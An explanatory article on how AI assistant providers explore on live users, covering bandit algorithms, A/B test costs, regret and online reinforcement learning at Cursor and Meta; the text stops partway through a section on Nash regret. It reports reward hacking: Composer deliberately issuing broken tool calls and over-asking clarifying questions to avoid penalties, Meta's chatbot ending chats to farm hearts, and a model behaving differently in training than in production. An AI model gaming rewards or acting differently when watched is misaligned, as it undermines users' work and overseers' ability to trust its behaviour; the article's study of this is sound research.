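# The Cost and Safety of Exploring on Real Users in Deployed AI Assistants

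## What it means for an assistant to explore on its users

The company that runs an AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers most users with one current system while it looks for a better one. Laboratory tests only partly show whether a new system is better, so the company also has to give some users a changed version, such as a newer model or a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), and watch how they react. Exploration means giving a user an answer or a system that current evidence does not rank as best, in order to learn how good it is. Exploitation means giving the user whatever current evidence ranks as best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the mathematics of this tradeoff to the design of medical trials, where doctors wanted useful data with the least harm to the patients who supplied it.

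Suppose Maya and Tom both ask an assistant how to recover a rental deposit from a landlord who refuses to return it. Maya's answer comes from the default, the system already in service. Tom is randomly assigned an answer from a variant, a system under test. The default lists the steps and warns about the deadline for filing a claim. The variant gives a shorter, friendlier answer that omits the deadline. Tom likes it and gives it a thumbs-up.

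The provider now has one more data point on the variant, which it will combine with thousands of others to see which system gets more approval. It does not learn whether Tom got his deposit back, or what he would have thought of the default's answer, which he never saw. His thumbs-up is a reward signal, a measured reaction used as a stand-in for quality. In this case it does not match his user welfare, which is how well he actually fares.

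Tom may miss his deadline. He might equally have done better than Maya, since the provider is running the test to find out whether the variant is the stronger system. But what the provider learns from his use of the variant will mostly help later users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that later users impose on the current one, because an algorithm would pass over the option that currently looks best only to benefit future users.

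Some users object to A/B tests. *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026) started an argument on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter saw nothing inherently evil in such tests but thought it unacceptable for a test to sharply reduce a model's effectiveness. Another disagreed in the case of language models, because their results are already hard enough to reproduce.

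### The bandit model

The simplest mathematical model of the provider's problem is the multi-armed bandit, named for a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. There are K options, called arms, and T rounds. For an assistant, an arm is a model version, a system prompt or a way of answering, and a round is one user served. Each arm a has an average reward μ(a) between 0 and 1, which is unknown at the start. In every round the algorithm picks one arm and sees a reward from that arm only. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and anything else as 0, μ(a) is the share of users who would give a thumbs-up when served by that arm.

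The problem is hard because the algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can read in the evening how every other stock did. A shop setting prices is in between. A customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, so the shop learns about several prices from a single sale. An assistant that always answers with arm 1 learns nothing about arm 2, however many users it serves. Researchers measure an algorithm by its regret, the reward lost by not using the best arm from the start.

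The basic model also assumes that each arm's rewards come from a distribution that never changes. This fits an assistant badly, because people's expectations of it and the questions they bring change over time. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists methods that detect such drift and then reset or reweight what the learner has gathered.

Averages over all users can also hide which response style works best for which kind of question. Suppose a bandit has two arms, a brief style and a detailed style, and half of all questions are quick lookups while half are requests to debug a program. Users approve of the brief style on 90% of lookups and 50% of debugging requests. They approve of the detailed style on 60% of lookups and 80% of debugging requests. Each style averages 70%, so a plain bandit has no basis for choosing between them. A system that chooses the style based on the question, answering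 lookups briefly and debugging requests in detail, reaches 85%.

A contextual bandit allows for this. Before choosing, the algorithm sees a context, meaning whatever it knows about the question and the user, and it tries to learn a good policy, a rule that says which arm each context gets. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) uses the common linear form. A list of numbers X describes the person who arrives, every arm i has its own unknown list of weights β, and the reward is the weighted sum X·β plus noise. In the example above, if x is 0 for a lookup and 1 for a debugging request, the brief style earns 0.9 − 0.4x on average and the detailed style earns 0.6 + 0.2x. Writing rewards as a formula lets the algorithm use one user's rating to estimate rewards for similar users. The drawback is that there are more unknowns to estimate,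 especially with many features.

*Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) applies the bandit model directly to assistants. The arms are whole language models. The algorithm picks a model to answer each query, and the user reports whether they are satisfied. If not, the algorithm picks again, up to a fixed number of attempts. It tries to maximize total satisfaction across all users.

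### Three ways to explore

Different rules can be compared by what they would do with the same evidence. Suppose 2,000 users have seen the default and 70% liked it, while 100 have seen the variant and 60% liked it. The variant looks worse, but with only 100 ratings, its true rate could easily be five points or more above or below 60%.

Epsilon-greedy, the crudest rule, picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. A greedy policy always does the latter. With ε at 5% and two arms, 2.5% of users get the variant while it trails. Slivkins also analyses a schedule that shrinks ε over time, to roughly one over the cube root of the number of users served, which is about 10% at the thousandth user and 1% at the millionth. But the schedule doesn't depend on how the arms perform, so an arm that users hate gets the same share of random picks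 as one that is nearly as good as the leader. Slivkins counts this as a big flaw.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules treat each arm as if it were as good as the data still allow. UCB1 adds a margin of √(2 ln T / n) to each arm's average, where n is the number of users who have seen that arm, and picks the arm with the highest total. With T at 10,000, the default scores 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 and the variant scores 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03. No approval rate can exceed 1, but only the ranking matters, so the next user gets the variant. If the variant's approval stays at 60%, roughly the next 380 users get it too, because its margin has to shrink to about 0.2 before the default leads again. The rule uses no randomness, so the same history always produces the same choice.

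Thompson sampling, introduced in a 1933 paper, selects each arm with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. According to *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018), it needs a model of how rewards arise and a probability distribution over that model's unknown quantities, updated as data comes in. To choose an arm, the algorithm draws an approval rate for each arm from these distributions and serves the arm with the highest draw. In the example, if every rate was equally plausible before any data came in, the variant has slightly under a 2% chance of being better, so slightly under 2% of users get it.

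The rules differ most in how they handle limited evidence. The table repeats the example with a variant that only ten people have seen.

| Rule | 60 of 100 users liked the variant | 6 of 10 users liked the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 5% | 2.5% of users get it | 2.5% of users get it |
| UCB1, T = 10,000 | about the next 380 users get it | about the next 470 users get it |
| Thompson sampling | under 2% of users get it | about 21% of users get it |

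The UCB figures look alarming for a product with real users, but they are high largely because theorists chose a wide margin so that their proofs would hold for any problem. *Context-Adaptive Inference* gives a contextual version in which an adjustable factor, α, scales the exploration bonus, and a small α would cut those figures steeply. How any of these rules would behave inside an assistant is less certain than the arithmetic. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that researchers have tried many exploration schemes only in simplified settings, and that these schemes may fail where conditions change quickly and safety matters.

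### An A/B test, a bandit and a training run

In an A/B test, a provider randomly assigns users to the default system or a variant and compares the average results. The split normally stays fixed while the test runs. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance comes from the systems rather than from differences between their users. People then make a single decision, whether to launch the variant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs these tests on a small number of users after offline and safety checks, and collects data on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

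An A/B test followed by a launch matches an algorithm that Slivkins calls Explore-First, which tries each arm a set number of times and then uses the winner from then on. He calls its performance during the trial phase "terrible". Users in the losing group keep getting the losing system until the test ends, even if early results favor the other one. Keeping the variant's group small limits the damage if the variant loses.

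It is not always obvious in advance which group will get the worse system. OpenAI starts a test once it believes that a model is "potentially a good improvement", which is closer to a hope than a measurement. Users who stay on the default have the worse system if that belief is right, and users on the variant have it if the belief is wrong. Either way, some users get the option that the provider thinks is probably worse.

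A bandit algorithm changes the split of users automatically as results come in. In the Thompson example, the variant's share falls from 21% of users to under 2% as the number of ratings grows from ten to a hundred. But because earlier results decide who sees an arm next, the plain average for that arm can be misleading. For example, if an arm has a true approval rate of 50% and a rule tries it twice, then a third time unless both tries failed, the recorded average over many repetitions is about 46%. The average is too low because the rule stops after two failures, when a third try might have raised it.

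Training on live feedback changes the model itself. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated with reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In April 2025 the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to those signals. The same kind of feedback can therefore help choose between two finished systems in an A/B test and, when used in training, push the next system towards responses that get a thumbs-up.

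Training of this kind does not require exploration, because a company could train on ratings of the default's ordinary answers without serving anyone a variant. A company can also explore without training anything, by running an A/B test. The word "bandit" is also confusing because it refers to both a problem and the live algorithms for solving it. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online tutor with a bandit policy that picks the help to offer on each question, and a contextual policy that also uses data from the student's log. The designers optimized both policies offline and mention live adaptive sampling only as a possible extension.

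These activities can look identical to users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers, with a note that the user is "giving feedback on a new version". OpenAI might use the choice for a comparison, a training run or both. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user objects to doing unpaid testing and reports deleting the chat whenever the prompt appears, so the user loses the conversation and OpenAI loses the rating.

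### Deliberate and incidental variation

Two people can get different answers without any experiment. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the assistant usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Maya and Tom could therefore have read different advice even if both had been on the default. Neither would have been worse off beforehand, and the provider would not have been trying to learn anything from the difference.

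Randomness of this kind can still produce useful training data, and much early work on learning from human feedback relied on it. In the simplest scheme in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the model answers a prompt, then answers again until it produces a different text, and a rater compares the two. Researchers call this passive exploration because past ratings don't affect which answers the model produces. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) criticizes methods that rely on passive exploration alone for lacking a mechanism to encourage novelty, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the early approaches the same way.

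*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) explains that a model may never produce the best answer if it gives that answer a tiny probability. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of including it. Passive variation produces answers similar to those the model already tends to write.

Deliberate exploration uses past feedback to decide what to show. One method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* has the model write several candidate responses, scores them with a reward model (a program trained to predict human ratings), and randomly picks two, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them. If two candidates score 1 and 0, a single draw picks the higher-scored one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1. The method does not account for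 how uncertain the scores are.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, pull the ingredients apart more cleanly. Their team at Google DeepMind trained Gemma, a model with about nine billion parameters. For the final comparison the model always took its likeliest next token, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. To collect feedback they let it draw from the five likeliest tokens instead, because a choice between varied answers carries more information. So the team used ordinary sampling noise on purpose, though the noise had no particular target. (It also had a hard edge: an answer that needs the sixth-likeliest token at any point cannot appear.)

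One of their algorithms then updated the model after every batch of 64 prompts, writing sixteen answers to each prompt and asking for a preference between two picked at random. Another kept the rapid updates but also estimated how uncertain its reward model was, and used that estimate to choose which answers to compare. Only this last one explores in the directed sense, and with fewer than 20,000 comparisons it matched conventional training on 200,000. The tenfold saving comes from the combined changes, since the baseline also lacked the rapid updates and a small adjustment that kept training stable. A simulator trained on human preferences provided the ratings, so no live user had to read the answers the algorithm selected as most informative.

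## Why learning from deployment needs varied answers

A simulator can rate every answer an algorithm writes, but a live user reacts to at most the one answer they see. If an assistant gives every user its default answer, its log of thumbs-ups contains no feedback on the alternatives.

| Question | Default's answer | Variant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get my deposit back? | thumbs-up | |
| What does this error message mean? | no reaction | |
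| Can I freeze cooked rice? | thumbs-up | |
| Is this email too blunt? | thumbs-up | |

Three of the four users approved of the default. The log has no responses to the variant, so anywhere from none to all of the same four users might have approved of it.

*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem at a commercial search engine. A change to the engine may produce a results page that no users have seen, so the log has no clicks for it. Engineers can use a model of how people click to guess the missing reactions, but the team thought the errors of such models were probably much larger than the improvements engineers usually want to detect. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) points out the same gap in logs of AI-written text.

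### Why rarely shown answers give noisy estimates

Random assignment supplies some of the missing outcomes. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a 10% chance of getting the variant, 100 of them get it, and 60 of those approve. The standard estimate divides each observed reward (here, 1 for an approval) by p, the probability of showing that answer, so each approval counts as ten. The total is 600 approvals out of 1,000 users, or 60%. The estimate is correct on average for any p above zero, but its precision depends heavily on p.

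Li and colleagues give the variance for each logged user (the average squared error) as the average of r²(1/p − 1), where r is the reward for the answer under evaluation and p is the probability of showing it. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and 60% of users would give one, the variance is 0.6 × (1/p − 1), or 5.4 when p is 10% and 59.4 when p is 1%. A provider that cuts the variant's share from 10% to 1% therefore needs eleven times as many logged users for the same precision. With 10,000 users, the typical error is a little over two percentage points at 10% and nearly eight at 1%.

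*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives an extreme example. A system uses 10,000 displays to explore a million items, and viewers click on a poor item 1% of the time and on the best one 2% of the time. Even if every explored item is poor, the system collects about 100 clicks, mostly on items it has shown only once, which then have a 100% observed click rate. Exploring with an assistant is closer to this example than to a test of two systems, because a language model can write an enormous number of different replies to one question.

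Showing all options equally often gives the best protection against the worst case. Li and colleagues considered this too risky for user experience unless the provider knows that every option is reasonably good. They instead randomized around the existing system's choices for a small fraction of users and collected about 15 million impressions in a week. They also suggest setting a minimum value for p in the formula, which adds a small bias but can make the estimates much steadier.

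Bandit algorithms can make logs less useful for learning, because they protect users by moving quickly towards the arms that look best. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), the more efficient algorithms left logs that gave poor estimates for a policy that picks arms at random. Epsilon-greedy, which keeps trying weak arms, left logs that gave better estimates. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), existing estimators "fail drastically" on logs from a system that never varies its choices. The paper's remedy uses the natural variation in what people click on in a ranked list, but an assistant that shows one answer at a time has no such list.

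Most answers also get no rating. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, analyse a system that routes each prompt to one of K models and can obtain only m ratings. If each rating covers all K models' answers to a prompt, their upper bound on regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If it covers only the chosen model's answer, the bound is larger by a factor of √K, so with four models it is twice as large.

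### Cursor Tab and on-policy data

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Cursor says Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions to suggestions with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

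Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model should sometimes stay silent. Cursor builds this into the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For a different threshold c, the reward would be 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. Cursor's production reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

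The model gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. If it underrates a kind of suggestion that programmers would accept 40% of the time and stops showing it, there are no acceptances to correct the mistake. The training method, called a policy gradient, relies on the model behaving somewhat randomly, so that an underrated suggestion still appears now and then and can become more likely when programmers accept it.

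The method also needs on-policy data, meaning feedback on suggestions from the model it is currently adjusting. Suppose the old model proposed edit A 80% of the time and edit B 20% in some situation, and an update changes this to 30% and 70%. The old log now has too many As. Trainers could correct for this by counting each B 3.5 times (0.7 ÷ 0.2) and each A 0.375 times, but this brings back the noise that comes from dividing by small probabilities. The noise gets worse as suggestions get longer. If the new model gives every token a probability 5% higher than the old one did, a 100-token suggestion gets a weight of about 130. Reweighting also can't make up for missing feedback on edits the old model never wrote.

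Jackson and colleagues therefore send each update to users. They take 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect data for the next step. At that pace, a loop running around the clock would complete 12 to 16 rounds a day, and users would try the intermediate versions as well as the final one.

Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If so, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. Cursor does not publish the accept rate itself or describe how it ran the comparison.

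Live feedback also rules out some training methods. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of Cursor-style training. It explains that GRPO, a common method, does not work here because it compares several answers to the same prompt, and each live request yields only one response and one reaction. RLinf suggests first testing the system on users who opt in to experiments with new models.

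### Composer and reward hacking

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the updated model for regressions before deploying it.

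Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains in quality, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or error margins. Faster responses may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Cursor uses live learning alongside simulated training, and it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times more synthetic tasks than Composer 2. In August 2026, Cursor still said it was shipping improved checkpoints several times a day.

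The live loop also produced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Composer works by issuing tool calls, such as a request to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose an attempt at a hard task has a 20% chance of earning +1 and an 80% chance of earning −1. A genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example works like a score of 0. Training therefore pushed Composer towards deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

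In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not lower its score. Some of those questions were useful, since many requests are ambiguous. But the reward function never penalized Composer for asking, however often it did so, and without a correction the rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

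Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that hacks are harder to get away with. In simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so every hack becomes "a bug report". Cursor's examples support this only weakly. The company found the clarifying questions through its monitoring, and it doesn't credit user complaints with finding either problem. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but the pipeline was discarding the examples that would have recorded this. Staff can catch hacks in simulation too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, during simulated training, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and how the team adds rewards to counter such habits.

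Meta's results are harder to reconcile with the claim. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a message. They trained chat models with different weights on that prediction and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per arm. A moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and an aggressive one by 28%.

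The aggressive model had also started ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!". The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users had rewarded this in the training data, where a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart. The score from a separate helpfulness model, which learned from paid annotators, fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the aggressive one. A company that looked only at hearts would have launched the aggressive model. The team found the problem by reading the model's replies.

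Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The other messages give almost no sign of whether people liked the change.

Cursor's argument depends on the reward "truly captur[ing] what users want", a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Reward hacking happens when it does not. Programmers have a reason to delete code that doesn't work, so counting the edits that users keep probably protects against reward hacking better than counting hearts or thumbs-ups, which record a moment's approval.

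### Substitutes for live users

Paid raters can supply feedback that deployment logs lack, because a company can show them both answers to the same question, including answers too risky to show a customer. But a rater has to guess what somebody else wanted. In an example from Li and colleagues, a rater would give Tom Cruise's official website a high score for the search "tom cruise", while the logs suggested that people typing it were often more interested in news about him. For the search "CCN", a rater may have no idea whether the person meant CNN.

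A reward model trained on past reactions can screen out many weak candidates before any user sees them. Han and colleagues used one to score ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The predicted changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in live A/B tests. However, ten is a small number, and the team had not directly optimized any of those versions for hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

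Simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person, allow unlimited variation at no risk to anyone, as long as they behave like people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant against different simulators, keeping the judges and everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. When the simulator had been fine-tuned on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

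On an automated benchmark, using a larger user simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it role-played. The assistant improved in areas such as clarity and detail, but not significantly in numerical accuracy or code correctness. The fine-tuned simulator had learned from real conversations with OpenAI's models, so it still relied on data from earlier users.

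In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched those people. The best simulator scored 76.0, against 92.7 for one group of people compared with another. Simulated customers were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where a person would have objected. As a result, the agent's success rate looked higher than it was with people. Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did.

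The two studies are in some tension. UserLM-8B, one of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, uses the fine-tuning recipe that Suh and colleagues followed, and it scored only 62.0, below nearly all the general-purpose models in the main results. The explanation may be that customer service differs from open conversation, or that a simulator can be useful for training without closely resembling a user. Either way, a company cannot use a simulator's resemblance to people to predict how good an assistant it will help train.

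In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production.

Staff can try early versions of a model before users do. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding model from the companies Cognition and Applied Compute. Employees who tried early versions found that the model flagged many harmless changes as bugs, so the team changed the training objective to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The team also measured how long testers waited before switching to something else, and used this to set a penalty for slow answers. With this approach, bad versions reach employees, who know what they are testing, instead of users. But engineers at a company that builds coding tools may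 be more patient or more skilled than its customers.

Companies can also replay stored conversations through a new model to see what it would have answered. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that this doesn't reveal how users would have rated those answers. Ratings already in the log are a poor guide to this because people choose which model to use. For example, a reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and rate it more highly than other readers would.

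Their solution is a small experiment that assigns models at random. Its ratings show how people in general score a given answer to a given question, and applying those scores to the replayed answers gives an estimate of how well each model would do. The large log only reduces the noise. The replayed answers have to be of a kind that people in the experiment could have received, so the method can't rate a style that no participant could have seen. It also covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on the answer they got.

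Developers often run a live test even when a system has learned from offline logs. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medication assistant that learned from such logs to ask about symptoms before recommending over-the-counter drugs. Before relying on it, its developers ran a four-week A/B test against the previous system on a significant portion of their traffic.

Sometimes users write the missing answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model at Tencent that was trained on what programmers ended up writing after it made a suggestion. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever is then between the two as the right answer. Another language model trims that text to a suitable length. The company reports that the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A rejected suggestion comes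 with a correction, which is far more informative than a thumbs-down. However, the correction may be biased towards the suggestion the programmer had just read. The method also needs a user who finishes the job on the same screen, whereas someone who gets bad advice about a rental deposit, for example, does not go back and type in a better answer.

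## Counting the cost to users: regret and what it misses

Theorists count the cost of exploration to users as cumulative regret. For each user, they subtract the average reward of the arm the user got from the average reward of the best arm, and then add up the differences:

R_T = Σ [μ* − μ(a_t)], summed over users t = 1 to T.

Here μ* is the best arm's average reward and a_t is the arm that user t got. If 70% of users approve of the default and 69% approve of the variant, each user who gets the variant adds 0.01 to the total regret, and users who get the default add nothing. Showing the variant to a thousand users therefore yields, on average, ten fewer thumbs-ups than showing them the default.

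Simple regret measures only the gap between the best arm and the arm the company finally chooses. A company that shows this variant to 500,000 people and then correctly keeps the default has a simple regret of zero and a cumulative regret of 5,000 thumbs-ups. A company that launches the variant after ten encouraging ratings loses almost no thumbs-ups during the test, but then loses an average of 0.01 for every later user. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a drug trial to show the moral difference. Simple regret leaves out the early patients. Average regret, which is R_T divided by T, includes them, but it can still look good if doctors test drugs carelessly on a few patients at the start.

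### Why some loss is unavoidable

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no consistently good policy can keep its regret from growing. "Consistently good" means that regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whichever arm happens to be best. For two arms, they showed that the regret of such a policy must in the long run grow at least as fast as

(Δ / KL) × ln T,

where Δ is the gap between the arms and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can tell the worse arm from the best one. For approval rates of 69% and 70%, KL is about 0.00024 and Δ/KL is about 42. Each tenfold increase in the number of users therefore adds about 97 lost thumbs-ups.

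The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on a good variant. If a policy drops the variant after n exposures because it looks worse, those n users may have been an unlucky sample. If the variant is really better, every later user gets the worse option. To stop the resulting expected regret from growing in proportion to T, the policy has to reduce the chance of this mistake to roughly 1/T. The chance of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially as n grows, so n has to grow like ln T. A policy that never tries the variant has no regret when the default is best, but it incurs regret on every user when the default isn't.

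This result assumes a fixed gap between the arms. The bound is higher if the gap is the worst possible for a given number of users, T. Barman and colleagues cite a known lower limit on average regret of order √(k/T) for k arms, so the total regret grows at least like √(kT). The worst gaps are so small that data from T users can barely reveal them.

### What an A/B test costs

Statisticians often plan A/B tests with a rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm:

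n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the approval rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The rule gives the test a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a difference of size d (the power). To meet both conditions, d has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance error in the measured difference, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, and the rule rounds it up to 16.

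With a 70% thumbs-up rate and a difference of one point, n is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01², or 33,600 users per arm. If the variant is the worse system, the users who get it give 33,600 × 0.01 = 336 fewer thumbs-ups than they would have given the default. In general the loss is n × d, which simplifies to 16p(1 − p)/d. The d in the denominator means that small differences cost more in total to detect than large ones:

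| Difference to detect | Users per arm | Thumbs-ups lost if the variant is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,344 | 67 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 168 |
| 1 point | 33,600 | 336 |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 | 672 |
| 0.1 points | 3,360,000 | 3,360 |

Halving the difference halves each user's expected loss but quadruples the number of users needed to detect it, so the total loss doubles. A company with a large user base can reduce this loss by splitting traffic unevenly. If millions of people stay on the default, its average has almost no chance error, and the variant needs only about 16,800 users for the same precision, which halves the loss when the variant is worse.

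The same rule gives a worse result for rare harms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the default leads to serious harm, and the variant doubles this to two in 10,000. With p as the average of the two rates, the rule requires 16 × 0.00015 / 0.0001² = 240,000 users per arm. About 24 users of the default and 48 users of the variant would be harmed during the test, so the company would harm about 24 extra people by running it. The test would still have a one in five chance of missing the problem. If it does and the company launches the variant, 100 million uses would harm about 10,000 more people than the default would.

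A test sized to detect a change in thumbs-ups would probably miss the increase in harm. With 33,600 users per arm, the company would expect about three cases of harm on the default and seven on the variant, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Even if the company counted these cases, the test would flag the variant less than one time in five.

### A fixed test against a bandit

Whether a bandit's shifting split causes less regret than a fixed split depends on the size of the gap between the arms. The table compares the two over a million users. The fixed tests use the sample sizes above, and the tests in the first two rows are both sized for a one-point difference. The bandit figures assume that each arm's measured average stays at its true rate.

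| What is true of the variant | Fixed test | UCB1 | UCB1 with a fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% approve, against 70% for the default | 336 thumbs-ups lost | about 1,140 | about 370 |
| 60% approve, against 70% for the default | 3,360 thumbs-ups lost | about 250 | about 55 |
| It harms 2 in 10,000, against 1 for the default | 24 extra people harmed | about 49 | about 14 |

UCB1 does far better than the fixed test when the variant is much worse than anyone expected, and far worse when the gap is small. Its margin allows for very noisy rewards, so it keeps returning to an arm that trails by a single point. For the rare harm, it would still split users almost evenly after a million people. The last column shows UCB1 with its margin multiplied by the standard deviation of one reward, which is 0.46 for thumbs-ups and about 0.012 for the rare harm. This version matches or beats the fixed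 test, but the company has to know the standard deviation in advance, and the narrower margin makes it more likely that users are sent to the wrong arm because of unlucky early results.

The fixed test also has a loss that the table leaves out. If the arms differ by one point and the company launches whichever has the higher average in the test, it will pick the wrong arm about one time in 400. The expected loss from this mistake is about 22 thumbs-ups over the rest of the million users, and about 23,000 over a billion users. A consistent policy avoids this steady growth by continuing to check which arm is better.

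The comparison overstates how well bandits handle rare harms, because it assumes that the algorithm gets data on each harm as it happens, rather than weeks later or never. A bandit that optimizes only for thumbs-ups would send more users to the harmful variant if people liked it better.

### Adding up unlike losses

Regret measures all losses on a single scale. Suppose the variant that doubles the rare harm also raises approval by a tenth of a percentage point. Over 240,000 exposures, it earns 240 extra thumbs-ups and harms 24 extra people. If each harm is recorded only as one missing thumbs-up, the variant comes out more than 200 thumbs-ups ahead. If the company instead counts each harm as more than ten lost thumbs-ups, the variant comes out behind. But someone has to choose that weight, and the mathematics of regret doesn't determine it.

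The bandit model also doesn't account for lasting harm. It treats each user as new, limits their loss to one unit of reward, and includes nothing that happens to them afterward. A programmer who rejects a bad suggestion recovers in a second. If Tom misses his deadline and loses his deposit, better answers for later users won't return it. Regret has the same maximum in both cases, and because Tom gave his answer a thumbs-up, his loss is counted as zero.

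Total regret is also the same whether 33,600 people each lose a little or one group, such as people writing in a second language, bears nearly all the loss.

### Nash regret

Barman and colleagues replace the average in regret with a geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of all T users' expected rewards. Economists call this quantity Nash social welfare. Nash regret is the best arm's average reward minus the geometric mean.

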